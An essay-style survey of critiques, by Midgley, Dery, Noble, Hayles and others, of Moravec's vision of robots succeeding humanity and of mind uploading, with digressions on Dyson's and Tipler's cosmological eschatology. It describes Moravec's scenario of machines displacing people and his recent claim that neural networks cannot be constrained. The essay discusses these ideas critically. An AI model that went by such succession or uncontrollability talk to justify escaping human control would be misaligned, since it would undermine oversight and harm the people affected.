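# Humanist, feminist and cultural critiques of the idea that disembodied machines will succeed humanity

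## What vision of machine successors were the critics answering, and who were they?

Machine succession is the replacement of humanity by intelligent machines as the leading form of life or mind. Fiction has long treated it as a catastrophe. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s, robot workers destroy the people who built them. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, some roboticists and futurists, most of them in the United States, began to describe a similar outcome as desirable. Many also hoped to take part in it through mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Writers of the time often called this "downloading".

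Between 1992 and 1999, the philosopher Mary Midgley, the cultural critic Mark Dery, the historian David Noble and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles published books that attacked this hope or the habits of thought behind it. Feminist scholars of technology were also writing on the subject. These critics did not form a school, and they disagreed about what was wrong.

### Moravec's forecast

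The fullest statement of the vision came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Born in 1948, Moravec built robots from childhood and helped design planetary rovers for NASA as a doctoral student at Stanford. He told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that as a boy he was very disappointed to realise he was not a robot.

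Moravec argued that genes built human bodies, but that people also inherit culture, which is stored in nervous systems, libraries and, increasingly, computers, and which changes far faster than genes do. So far culture has needed human beings to carry it. He expected that to end once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves. Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and humanity, in a passage of *Mind Children* that organism.earth reproduces, would find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He welcomed this prospect. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called the machines children of our minds, which would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. His welcome depends heavily on the assumption that they would share those goals and values.

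To predict when the change would come, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article he adapted from the first book, starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. About a million fibres leave the retina, each carrying some ten results a second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one comparable result. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions a second, roughly the speed of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

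The price of computation had fallen about a thousandfold every twenty years since the beginning of the century. On that trend, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty, or around 2030. The compromise factor looks arbitrary, but a tenfold error in either direction would move the date by less than seven years. Software was the weaker part of the forecast, because Moravec had no comparable curve for it. He expected robotics to fill the gap by adding abilities to machines in roughly the order animals had acquired them.

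Moravec's later essay *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) added a timetable of four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, with the brainpower of a reptile from 2000, a mammal from 2010, a primate from 2020 and a human from 2030. The robots would take over industry and put people out of work. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay the proceeds out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Voters would keep these companies in line by writing human law into their software. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a short magazine account of Moravec's second book, reported his suggestion that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

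The safeguards in Moravec's scheme cover only Earth. Anyone who wanted to grow past broad human limits would have to give up their legal status as a human, along with the vote and the right to live on the planet, in exchange for a severance payment and freedom in space. Moravec called these emigrants "Exes", as he did company divisions whose parent firms had failed. No built-in law would hold for long in space. Neighbours would probably eat an Ex that failed to keep up with them, and use its matter and useful thoughts for their own purposes. Moravec remarked that this might be routine for people who stayed on Earth too long before leaving.

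Hans Moravec agreed to an interview in April 2026, after what *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) describes as nearly two decades of public silence. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a new interview, he thinks AI is developing broadly as he predicted and still regards the replacement of humanity as a natural handover between generations. The one mistake he concedes is expecting engineers to write advanced AI module by module, whereas today's neural networks develop their abilities from data. He concludes that people will not be able to constrain these networks, which removes the main safeguard of his 1994 scheme.

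### Uploading and pattern identity

Moravec first published on uploading in 1978, in the science fiction magazine *Analog*, according to *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), a religion scholar's study of how the vision spread. Readers remembered the version in *Mind Children*, an operation that Moravec described again in his 1989 article.

The patient lies fully conscious, with only the skull anaesthetised, beside a computer that has no program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and recording the pulses that pass among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general knowledge of how brains work to write a program that models this layer, then adjusts it until its signals match those of the tissue almost perfectly. While the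 patient holds down a button, electrodes override the layer and feed in the program's output instead. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the replaced cells and moves on to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, and the body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient opens the eyes of a new body, in a chosen style and colour.

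The argument depends on the gradual pace. At no single step does the patient seem to lose anything, so it is hard to name the moment at which one person died and another took over. The story also assumes that a program can do whatever brain tissue does. Brad Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a long and mostly admiring review in *The New Yorker*, complained that Moravec took it for granted that the mind is a kind of machine, and so passed over the central dispute in AI.

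Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, answered the patient who objects that the result is only a copy by distinguishing two views of personal identity. Body identity holds that the stuff of a human body defines the person, so a person survives only if that stuff continues. Pattern identity holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery supports it. If the process survives, so does the person, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to a message, which remains one message however many times a printer reproduces it.

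This led Moravec to some odd conclusions. If a machine scans a man, dismantles him and builds two duplicates elsewhere, then on Moravec's view there is at first still only one person, and destroying either duplicate immediately kills nobody. If both live for a year, they become two people, and killing one is murder. With a recent backup tape, a fatal accident would be a small loss, because only the experiences since the recording would disappear. Moravec acknowledged that he had started from strict materialism and arrived at something very like dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate things, because a mind that can move from one machine to another has an identity apart from any of them. The critics would later emphasize this dualism.

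### The Extropians and the popular press

Moravec's keenest readers included the Extropians, a group centred in California. They were the libertarian wing of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including death, by technology. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, or disorder. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several members, described the group in *The Extropian Creed* (2000). Its founder, Max More, who trained in philosophy, launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 with a friend who called himself T.O. Morrow. They printed 50 copies of the first issue. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers when it moved to the web in 1997. Most members wanted little or no government, and the group's doctrine explicitly excluded socialists.

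Goertzel calls Moravec a hero of the group, though Moravec's views did not entirely match the group's. In his conversation with Blair in about 1993, Moravec said that a world of robot labour would need the redistribution that socialist societies practise, "despite my free-market reflexes". The magazine regularly discussed uploading. The reading list in Filiss's *Uploading*, a hostile essay from the anarchist press, includes four *Extropy* articles on the subject from 1992 to 1994, by David Ross, Moravec, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and the economist Robin Hanson.

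Popular science books, and the magazines that reviewed and imitated them, spread the idea beyond a few thousand subscribers. In *Posthuman Pleasures*, a review of Hayles, Dennis Weiss names two such books, Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil's book appeared in 1999, too late for Midgley, Dery or Noble to answer it in the books that brought them into this dispute. Weiss also describes two covers of *Wired*. The February 2000 cover showed the engineer Kevin Warwick, who planned to link his nervous system to a computer through an implant. Two months later, the cover carried a mock dictionary entry defining "human" as an extinct species, to advertise an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared that machines would bring about human extinction. Geraci found that by 2010 ideas that had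 begun in a science fiction monthly were well established in professional journals and mainstream news. They are still circulating. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner whose host congratulated his guests on belonging to the last generation that would need to procreate biologically, since they could upload themselves instead.

### Being replaced and becoming a machine

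That host was talking about uploading, which is different from replacement by robots like Moravec's, though critics and enthusiasts have often conflated the two. In uploading, particular people would go on living in new hardware. In replacement, artificial minds that were never human would take over the economy and then the future, while humanity died out or lived on under protection. Replacement raises questions about power and consent, and about whether the successors' lives would have any value. Uploading raises the question of whether the person who wakes in the new body is the same person who was uploaded. People can accept or reject pattern identity, the view that a person survives if the pattern of their mind does, whether they welcome machine heirs or dread them.

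Moravec at first treated uploading and replacement by machines as separate outcomes. In 1986 he offered uploading as a remedy for the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area. By 1994 the distinction was fading. He described former humans and former companies trading designs in space until nobody could tell which had been which, and left it to the reader to decide whether humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself. In 1993 he had written in *Extropy* that the bodiless mind that uploading would eventually produce "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Filiss concluded from this that uploading might be the most perfect method ever devised of wiping out the human race, even if an unintentional one. Leithauser had already wondered whether man would make himself extinct on the day he made himself immortal.

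So the critics had some excuse for treating uploading and the displacement of people by machines as a single project, but doing so weakened their case. An argument that uploading is impossible, or that it kills the patient, does not refute the forecast that machines will displace people. If correct, it shows only that people could not escape displacement by uploading themselves.

### The critics and their charges

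Mary Midgley (1919–2018) taught philosophy at Newcastle and wrote about ethics, animals and the imagery scientists use when they address the public. Her *Science as Salvation* (1992) appeared before the vision reached its largest audience in the late 1990s. She wrote chiefly against physicists, among them Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler, who had speculated that intelligence would leave its present bodies, spread through the universe and last indefinitely. Her argument also applies to Moravec, who speculated about a similar outcome in which what he called a supercivilization spreads outward from the sun and turns nonliving matter into mind.

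Mark Dery, an American critic born in 1959, surveyed the computer subcultures of the period in *Escape Velocity* (1996). He had already raised his objections directly with Moravec in a 1993 exchange that Goertzel reports. David Noble (1945–2010), a historian of technology at York University in Toronto, had earlier written about managers' use of automation against skilled machinists. His *The Religion of Technology* (1997) traces the hope of regaining a lost perfection through the practical arts, from medieval monasteries to spaceflight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

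N. Katherine Hayles, born in 1943, trained in chemistry before turning to literature. She was teaching at the University of California, Los Angeles, when she published *How We Became Posthuman* in 1999. Hayles used "posthuman" for a view of the self as a pattern of information joined to machines, whereas transhumanists use it for a being beyond human limits. Weiss stresses that Hayles thought people had already become posthuman and were now choosing what kind to be. Feminist scholars who wrote on these questions included Donna Haraway, Allucquère Rosanne Stone, Anne Balsamo and Alison Adam.

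The critics made three main charges, but they did not all stress the same ones. Dery pressed the charge of contempt for the body hardest, and tied it to contempt for the people the future would leave behind. Hayles made a cooler version of this complaint in *How We Became Posthuman*. She traced an "erasure of embodiment" from Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine thought to Moravec's operation, and blamed a theory of information more than anyone's dislike of flesh.

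Noble, a historian, mainly argued that the vision was religion in disguise, citing the continuous history of the hope behind it. Midgley, a philosopher, made the same argument and objected to borrowing science's authority for promises of salvation. The feminist scholars argued that the vision was a male fantasy of minds without bodies and offspring without mothers. Noble supported them in an appendix on the masculine character of the millennium he had described. Hayles touched on the question less directly, by asking why Turing had introduced his test with a game about telling a man from a woman.

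## What did Mary Midgley think was wrong with science that promises salvation?

Midgley objected to the visions of the future that some scientists put in the last chapters of their books, though she had no quarrel with most scientists. In *Science as Salvation*, the book of her Gifford Lectures, Midgley (1992) called the idea of reaching salvation through science ancient, powerful and "by no means nonsense". In the seventeenth century, people studied nature as God's creation and believed the soul's purpose was to celebrate his glory. Later thinkers pushed God into the background but kept using the old conceptual maps as if these hardly needed revising.

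### How restraint led to daydreams

In *The Idea of Salvation Through Science*, an article from the same year, Midgley began with the common remark that people in a scientific age don't need religion. She argued that most people know little science, so scientific facts can't have replaced their faith. She concluded that the authority of science is "essentially moral". People admire scientists for claiming no more than they know and for facing a bleak world without making up cheerful stories about it. Midgley thought these virtues were real but not unique to science, and noted that scientists sometimes lack them.

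They are also negative virtues, which tell an inquirer what to leave out. Thrift makes sense only for someone who knows what the savings are for. In Midgley's account, philosophers of science who followed Karl Popper reacted against the sweeping Marxist and Freudian theories of the 1930s by reserving "science" for particular facts established by standard methods. They held that how those facts bore on politics, or on the rest of life, was a question that had nothing to do with science. Midgley called this "intellectual anorexia".

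People still needed a general picture of the world, because nobody can think without one. Even identifying a lump of carbon requires some chemistry, which belongs to a wider view of what the world contains. In *The Myths We Live By*, Midgley (2003) called such pictures "myths", meaning "imaginative patterns" that suggest how to interpret the world, not lies. Thinkers who believe they have given up myths therefore still hold one they have not examined, and may present it with the authority that science earned by restraint.

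Her main example in biology was Edward O. Wilson, the founder of sociobiology, who in 1978 offered readers a "mythology of scientific materialism" sustained by "blind hopes". Midgley separated three things that Wilson had run together. She shared his wonder at the natural world, but she thought he absurdly overrated how much of it his own science explained, and she found no support in any physical science for his hope of an ever-improving human future.

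Midgley's historical sequence is doubtful. The physicist J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that scientists would emerge as a new species and leave humanity behind, and Midgley had quoted the passage five years before her article. Bernal wrote before Popper had published his philosophy of science, so the daydreams can't all be a reaction to Popperian strictness. Her argument is stronger as a charge that these writers are inconsistent, because they demand proof from everyone else but not from themselves when they write about the future.

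### The escalator

In *Evolution as a Religion*, Midgley (1987) had already examined such prophecies among biologists. William Day ended an otherwise sober book on the origins of life by forecasting a superior species, "Omega man", within perhaps 10,000 years. Since natural evolution is far too slow, Day concluded that people would have to make him. Midgley traced this confidence to a picture of evolution as an escalator, rising from lifeless matter through animals to humanity and then to something higher. The picture came from Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck and Herbert Spencer. Charles Darwin distrusted it, and his theory arranges species as a branching bush, with no guarantee that any trend will continue.

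Moravec's timetable of robot generations, from reptile to human brainpower, relies on the same picture of evolution as an upward escalator that Midgley criticized. But he also supported his forecast with a curve of the falling price of computation, which anyone could check. So Midgley's objection counts much more against his sense that the sequence is natural than against the forecast itself.

Midgley had another complaint, which applies more fully to Moravec. Predictions need factual evidence and ideals need reasons of value, but she accused the prophets of presenting their chosen future as inevitable because it was good, and as obligatory because it was going to happen. Someone could accept all of Moravec's predicted dates and still ask why anyone should welcome the result.

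Midgley also doubted that people could design their superiors, whether by genetic engineering or artificial intelligence. She asked whether a child could invent an adult, or a crook an honest person. The argument fails for ability, since programmers had been losing to their own chess programs for years when she wrote. It is stronger for character, where she argued that designers project their faults into their work and that more ambitious work makes those faults more glaring. That is a good reason to question Moravec's assumption that the machines would share human goals and values, and to ask which humans' values they would share.

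### The Omega Point

By 1992 Midgley's main examples came from physics. *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, defended several versions of the idea that the universe's properties are tied to the existence of observers. Hallberg, in *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, accepted the weak version as true and important but found the strong ones poorly grounded in fact. He read the "final" version as a revision of the evolutionary cosmology of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist.

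The passage Midgley quoted describes the Omega Point, the end of the process, when life has gained control of all matter and forces in every universe that could logically exist. It has also stored an infinite amount of information, including everything it is logically possible to know. "And this is the end," Barrow and Tipler write. In a footnote, they suggest that a modern theologian might call this life omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient.

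Midgley said the kind of life that could do this was "Us, assisted by Our Machines", after people had become computer programs and filled outer space. Barrow and Tipler did not explain why storing all this information would be good. As Aristotle had pointed out, "storage is for use", so it cannot be the final aim of anything. She concluded that the real point was to avoid death.

In *The Physics of Immortality*, a bestseller that appeared after Midgley's lectures, Tipler proposed that superintelligent machines would bring back the dead. The philosopher Graham Oppy's *Colonising the Galaxies* sets out the book's assumptions. The universe must be closed, meaning that it stops expanding and collapses, and it must end in a single point. Life must spread everywhere soon after the moment of greatest expansion, then manage the collapse so that it survives to the end. The machines must build enormously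 powerful computers that can reproduce people perfectly. With all the information about the past available to them, they would then revive the dead as running programs. Because the computing never stops before the final point, the revived would live for ever.

This answers the objection about storage, since the purpose of the information is to resurrect people. It also supports Midgley's guess about the motive. Tipler opens his book by telling any reader who has lost a loved one or is afraid of death to "be comforted". Much later, he writes that he does not believe in the Omega Point and that its theoretical beauty is so far the only argument for it, but that it has a very good chance of being right. Oppy suspects that its beauty lies mainly in its promise to fulfil common human desires, and he finds no reason at all to think the theory true.

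### Dyson's arithmetic

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made a more careful proposal in *Time Without End* (Dyson, 1979), a journal article based on four lectures. He was answering Steven Weinberg, who had ended a popular book on the Big Bang by remarking that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems. Dyson hoped to make eschatology, the doctrine of last things, a respectable scientific discipline "and not merely a branch of theology". He openly defied the rule against mixing knowledge with values.

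Dyson first asked whether consciousness depends on the particular matter in a brain or only on its structure. Moravec's distinction between body identity and pattern identity is similar. If consciousness depends on the matter, life needs warmth and liquid water, and it will end when the galaxy's energy runs out. Dyson, who called himself a philosophical optimist, assumed "as a working hypothesis" that it depends only on structure. Life could then take whatever form suited a colder universe. If matter is stable in the long run only as dust grains a few microns across, life might come to resemble the intelligent cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*.

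The calculation rests on a scaling law that Dyson admitted nobody could test. According to the law, if all of a creature's energies were reduced by some factor and its surroundings were colder by the same factor, it would have the same experiences at a proportionally slower pace. The amount of experience per year therefore falls in proportion to temperature, while energy use per year falls with the square of temperature. A creature at half the temperature thinks half as much each year on a quarter of the energy, so each thought takes half as much energy. If life keeps cooling at a suitable rate, it can have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy.

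This simple version fails because of waste heat. As a body cools, the maximum power it can radiate into space falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than its heat production falls. Below a certain temperature it can't get rid of its own heat, so it must stay warmer than that, use energy at a steady minimum rate and eventually run out of energy.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. He supposed that life would be awake for a fraction of the time that shrank in proportion to its temperature, and would keep radiating heat while it slept. The rate of experience is then proportional to the square of temperature, and the rate of energy use to the cube. If temperature falls as time raised to the power −α, with α between 1/3 and 1/2, total experience is infinite and total energy use is finite. Dyson chose 3/8 as a specific value. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity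 could live for ever on roughly the energy that the sun radiates in eight hours.

Memory was also a problem, because a digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up. Dyson thought immortality would hardly be worth having if beings had to erase memories of their origins to make room for new experiences. He proposed storing memories in analog form instead, for example as the angle between two stars, which a civilisation could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded.

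Midgley imagined these descendants sleeping a good deal and, when awake, perhaps doing mathematics and talking quietly about it to each other. She said that Dyson had found a way of "dodging the second law of thermodynamics", the law that usable energy runs down, but his calculation obeys the law and accounts for the entropy that every moment of consciousness produces. Her deeper complaint was about the reason for wanting such a future. She said these writers explicitly held that life has no meaning for people now unless they can be sure that the species will go on for ever.

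### What cosmology did to the proposals

Tipler's scheme required the universe to collapse and Dyson's required it to expand forever, so they could not both come true. Dyson showed that in a uniform collapsing universe, speeding up life's clocks could not fit an infinite amount of experience into the time left. Midgley nevertheless treated the two schemes as instances of one fantasy.

In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density in empty space. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, worked out what this means for Dyson's argument. Such a universe never cools below a minimum temperature, so life cannot keep cooling, and any civilisation can reach only a finite amount of energy. In a little more than two trillion years, everything outside the local supercluster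 of galaxies will have faded from view. Dyson had calculated that the sky would always be full of galaxies, and he relied on this when he promised that new information would keep coming in.

Krauss and Starkman also argued that Dyson's plan fails in any expanding universe. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, which will eventually break. A system with finite memory must also erase some of its stored information, which uses energy, so it can have only a finite number of thoughts. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney agreed that life cannot last forever if there is a cosmological constant, but disputed the general argument. They argued that if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, thins out fast enough, the minimum temperature keeps falling and hibernation can work. They described their reply as speculative and conceded that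 a finite being can store only a finite number of memories, so every individual would still die even though life itself might continue forever.

The question of the universe's fate has since reopened. Measurements from two large galaxy surveys suggest that dark energy changes over time, and *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) puts the statistical significance at 4.2 sigma. In its model, the universe collapses about 20 billion years from now. This is one model among several, and in the standard one, described in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the universe still expands and cools for ever. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a remote possibility. Dark energy might also decline towards zero without ever turning negative, and *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) finds that the universe's lifetime would then still be infinite. On Freese and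 Kinney's terms, that kind of decline could suit Dyson. A collapse would remove one of the many objections to Tipler.

### Whether the moral objection needs the physics

Most of Midgley's case would survive if Dyson's physics were right. Even if he had proved that life could last for ever, she could still have asked what it would be for and why its length should decide whether life now has meaning. For the same reason, Krauss and Starkman's argument that life must eventually end does not strengthen her case. It disappoints only people who already want an endless future.

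Midgley's argument does not apply to the more moderate view that a longer future would be better, because it would contain more lives and discoveries, but that a finite one would still have worth. Dyson's lectures fit this view. He rejected Weinberg's word "pointless" and looked forward to new worlds and a growing domain of life. In the lecture that discusses meaning and purpose, he did not say that human life is meaningless unless it lasts for ever, and Midgley's article quotes nobody who said so.

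The objection about storage does not apply to Dyson either, because *Is Life Analog or Digital?* defines life by "the active use of information", as opposed to passive storage. He and Midgley agreed on that point.

Midgley's charge that the hope is groundless depends on the physics. She called two beliefs superstitions: that future progress is inevitable and predestined, and that people are really the same as computer programs. Dyson's hope had respectable grounds in 1979, when astronomers had no evidence that the universe's expansion was accelerating. He also stated his assumptions, so later physicists could test it, which is not usually possible with superstitions. The belief about programs fits Barrow and Tipler well. According to the summary of Midgley's discussion in Gustafson's *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation* (1993), they treat humans as a type of computer and the body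 as its hardware. Dyson had left the underlying question open and expected experimental biology to answer it. Midgley's article does not argue against the belief in any detail. It recommends Thomas Aquinas's view that soul and body are continuous, which offers an alternative but does not refute the belief.

Midgley also made an argument about priorities. Gustafson, a theologian who largely admired the book, quotes her view that if this is the only life anybody has, the misery in which many people spend it becomes more obviously scandalous, and "salvation is needed now". This argument has force against anyone who would divert money or attention from present suffering to the conquest of space, but little against a calculation about what might happen after the stars go out, because nobody has to give up anything for it.

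### Did she attack straw men?

Butterflies and Wheels' *Fighting Straw Men* accuses Midgley of attacking positions that her opponents did not hold. Its main example is her long quarrel with Richard Dawkins over *The Selfish Gene*. Dawkins repeatedly explained that he was not recommending selfishness, and the essay accuses her of ignoring him each time. It also complains that she defined "scientism" to suit herself and then applied the term to Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, who had put his hopes in science. The essay does not discuss the Omega Point or Dyson.

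The charge fails in the case of Barrow and Tipler. Midgley quoted them at length, including a footnote, and Tipler later published claims more extravagant than any she had attributed to him.

Midgley was partly unfair to Dyson. She quoted his sentence about new things always happening however far we go into the future, but left out its opening condition, "If my view of the future is correct", and introduced the rest as a "happy result" of his scheme. She also dropped the phrase "new worlds to explore" without marking the cut, although it bears directly on her joke about bored mathematicians. Dyson had warned his audience that his answers might only reflect his optimism. He also listed questions he could not answer, such as whether anything could do the work of muscle, nerve or brain at very low temperatures.

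Scientists sometimes told Midgley that nobody takes last chapters seriously. She replied that speculation is excusable only if the writer labels it as myth, as Plato did, and explicitly withdraws any claim to scientific status. In his later book *Infinite in All Directions*, Dyson announced that he was giving up any pretence of scientific respectability and would mix science with science fiction. Gustafson cites this passage as evidence that Dyson was more candid than Midgley allowed. The later book comes close to meeting her standard, but the 1979 paper does not, because Dyson wanted it to count as science and physicists checked it as science.

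## Is the hope for machine successors a religion in disguise, and would that count against it?

Midgley described scientists who had pushed God into the background and gone on using the old maps. David Noble thought that many technologists had never pushed God aside. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he traced a thousand-year-old belief that inventions can help restore humanity to perfection. In *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, a newspaper review of the book, Scialabba remarks that people now call almost anything a religion, even vegetarianism. Noble, however, said that he intended his thesis "literally and historically". He argued that technology and Christianity had grown up together and that religious belief still pervaded the work of engineers.

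### From the monastery to the moon

Noble's account begins at the ninth-century court of Charles the Bald. Until then, Christian thinkers had treated useful arts such as blacksmithing as a distraction from spiritual things, or at best a comfort for fallen humanity. According to Stalder's review of *The Religion of Technology*, the philosopher John Scotus Erigena broke with this tradition by treating the arts as a means of salvation. He held that people had known these arts in paradise but that the Fall had obscured this knowledge. He thought they could regain part of their original likeness to God by studying and practising the arts.

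Monks acted on the idea, and Benedictine houses built windmills, watermills, clocks and forges. Noble connects this to millenarianism, the expectation of a coming perfect age, named after the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Its great medieval prophet was the twelfth-century abbot Joachim of Fiore. People who shared his expectation saw progress in the arts as both a sign that the new age was near and a way to prepare for it.

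Noble finds the same hope in Francis Bacon, the English statesman who drew up a programme for modern science in the early seventeenth century. Trotter (1998), in a review also titled *The Religion of Technology*, reports that Bacon called men "mortal gods" and predicted that they would create a new species. Isaac Newton saw himself as a prophet who was learning to read the creator's mind. He fits awkwardly into a history of technology because, by Stalder's account, he took no interest in the practical use of his discoveries. Protestants in America, by contrast, took each new invention as evidence that their country was advancing towards perfection.

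The 1999 paperback of Noble's *The Religion of Technology* follows this history with four chapters on modern projects. "Armageddon" covers atomic weapons, "The Ascent of the Saints" space exploration, "The Immortal Mind" artificial intelligence and "Powers of Perfection" genetic engineering.

The space chapter has the best evidence, because the people in it were practising Christians who spoke for themselves. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis in a Christmas Eve broadcast in 1968, and Trotter notes that the reading was not spontaneous. On the moon the following July, Buzz Aldrin asked Mission Control for radio silence, took communion with a kit from his pastor and read from the Bible. These scenes show that the astronauts were devout, but not that religion was the reason for the missions. The evidence in the bomb chapter is weaker still. Stalder points out that the American government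 planned the weapon centrally under the pressure of a world war, which left little room for any other motive.

### "The Immortal Mind"

Noble starts his account of AI with René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who separated mind from body. Descartes regarded the mind as a heavenly gift and the body as "always a hindrance to the mind in its thinking", and he believed that thinking without a body was both possible and desirable. In Trotter's summary, this raised the problem of how to free the immortal mind from its prison. Later mathematicians looked for exact rules that would reproduce thought. George Boole turned logic into a kind of algebra in the nineteenth century, and Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic in the early twentieth. Once reasoning meant handling symbols by fixed rules, a machine could in principle do it. Noble argued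 that AI researchers then came to see the machine as a step towards personal immortality.

Much of his evidence is quotations from people in and around the field, and some carry much more weight than others. Alan Turing, for example, wrote in his 1950 paper on machine thought that the builders of thinking machines would be instruments of God's will, "providing mansions for the souls" that God creates. The Los Angeles Times' *Of God and the Machine*, a mostly admiring review, allows that Turing may have been sarcastic. The context supports that suspicion. Turing was telling people who believed that God gives souls only to human beings that their belief was no obstacle to his project, and he remarked that theological arguments did not much impress him.

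The AI historian Daniel Crevier argued that belief in survival after death is compatible with the view that mind arises from physical processes, since another material could support the mind once the brain is gone. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, an essay on religious talk about technology, records Noble's quip in response: Christ was resurrected in a new body, so why not a machine? Crevier's remark shows that one person can hold both beliefs, but not whether either led to the other. Pamela McCorduck, another chronicler of AI, called the enterprise "god-like" and described it as a reach for the transcendent, but this was an outsider's interpretation of the builders.

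The computer scientist Edward Fredkin taught courses at MIT and Stanford on saving the world, and hoped for a "global algorithm" that would bring peace and harmony. He also built a refuge in the Caribbean in case of nuclear war. Fredkin had a utopian hope and a reasonable fear, but Noble would need a further argument to show that either was Christian. A researcher in artificial life, the study of programs that imitate living things, told an interviewer that he felt like God and was God to the universes he created, but novelists say much the same about their characters.

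Two of the people Noble cites come closer to the idea of machine succession. Earl Cox predicted that technology would soon let humans "change into something else altogether" and so escape the human condition. Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and novelist, said that mankind's "manifest destiny" was to pass the torch of life and intelligence to the computer. In the nineteenth century, "manifest destiny" was a slogan for the expansion of the United States across the continent, which many Americans considered God's plan. Rucker's phrase therefore supports Noble's account of American Protestantism better than a direct mention of God would have.

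Noble's most important example is Moravec, who wrote that with enough scattered copies "our permanent death would be unlikely" and who foresaw a thinking universe enjoying "an eternity of pure cerebration". Like many religions, Moravec offers a life without end, but he doesn't rely on a god to provide it.

Noble can point to the religious faith of Descartes and Boole, but from Turing onwards his evidence is mostly religious vocabulary, plus a few promises of immortality. Ideas do pass to later generations who no longer profess the original faith, but a historian has to trace the route. A historian can do this in cosmology, from the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin to Tipler. A similar line from a theologian to Moravec would make a strong case that the hopes in robotics also came from religion, but the quotations do not show one.

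The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich talked to researchers who were building artificial life at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. He found that biblical stories of creation and salvation "haunted" their explanations of why a computer might be a world. His evidence shows that their thinking about their work contained inherited religious ideas, but not that those ideas were why they did it.

### Religion, money and war

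Noble concluded from this history that modern technologies had failed to meet basic human needs because they had never really been meant to. Their makers wanted to rise above mortal concerns and were "inspired more by prophets than by profits". He added that the promised perfection had always been for a few.

Stalder admired the book's force but complained that Noble does not separate Protestants from Catholics, or one Protestant doctrine from another. Noble also ignores Max Weber, the German sociologist who argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* that Calvinists, anxious about whether God had chosen them, learned habits of disciplined work and saving that suited capitalism. This rival account of how religion shaped the modern economy does not involve regaining Adam's powers. If both influences were at work, Noble's readers can't tell how much the millenarian one contributed.

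Trotter, writing in an anarchist journal, objected that Noble does not connect his critique of religion to a critique of capital. He also noticed how little Noble says about the Soviet Union. This omission matters because the Soviet space programme is the nearest thing to a test of Noble's thesis. An officially atheist state put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, evidently without needing religious astronauts. Noble could have replied that Russian rocketry had religious roots of its own, since its pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had known Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Moscow librarian who wanted science to raise the dead. That would help to explain Tsiolkovsky's interest in space, but the Soviet government paid for rockets because they could carry warheads.

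Scialabba thought that Noble sometimes strained to fit everything into his pattern, and named profit and state power, along with fantasies of transcendence, as the forces that have ruled technology. The younger Noble would have agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had earlier explained automated machine tools by managers' desire to control their workers, for which they would accept a less efficient machine. That explanation doesn't involve religion, and it fits the early history of AI well. Several founders of the field began in wartime weapons research or code-breaking, and Marvin Minsky, its leading promoter, worked for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

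The Frailest Thing argues in Noble's favour that projects as vast as spaceflight or AI need equally large motives, perhaps something akin to religious devotion. But the essay's example is the Cold War, which cast space exploration as a battle for survival between civilisations. Fear of the Soviet Union was a large enough motive without religious ideas such as Joachim of Fiore's.

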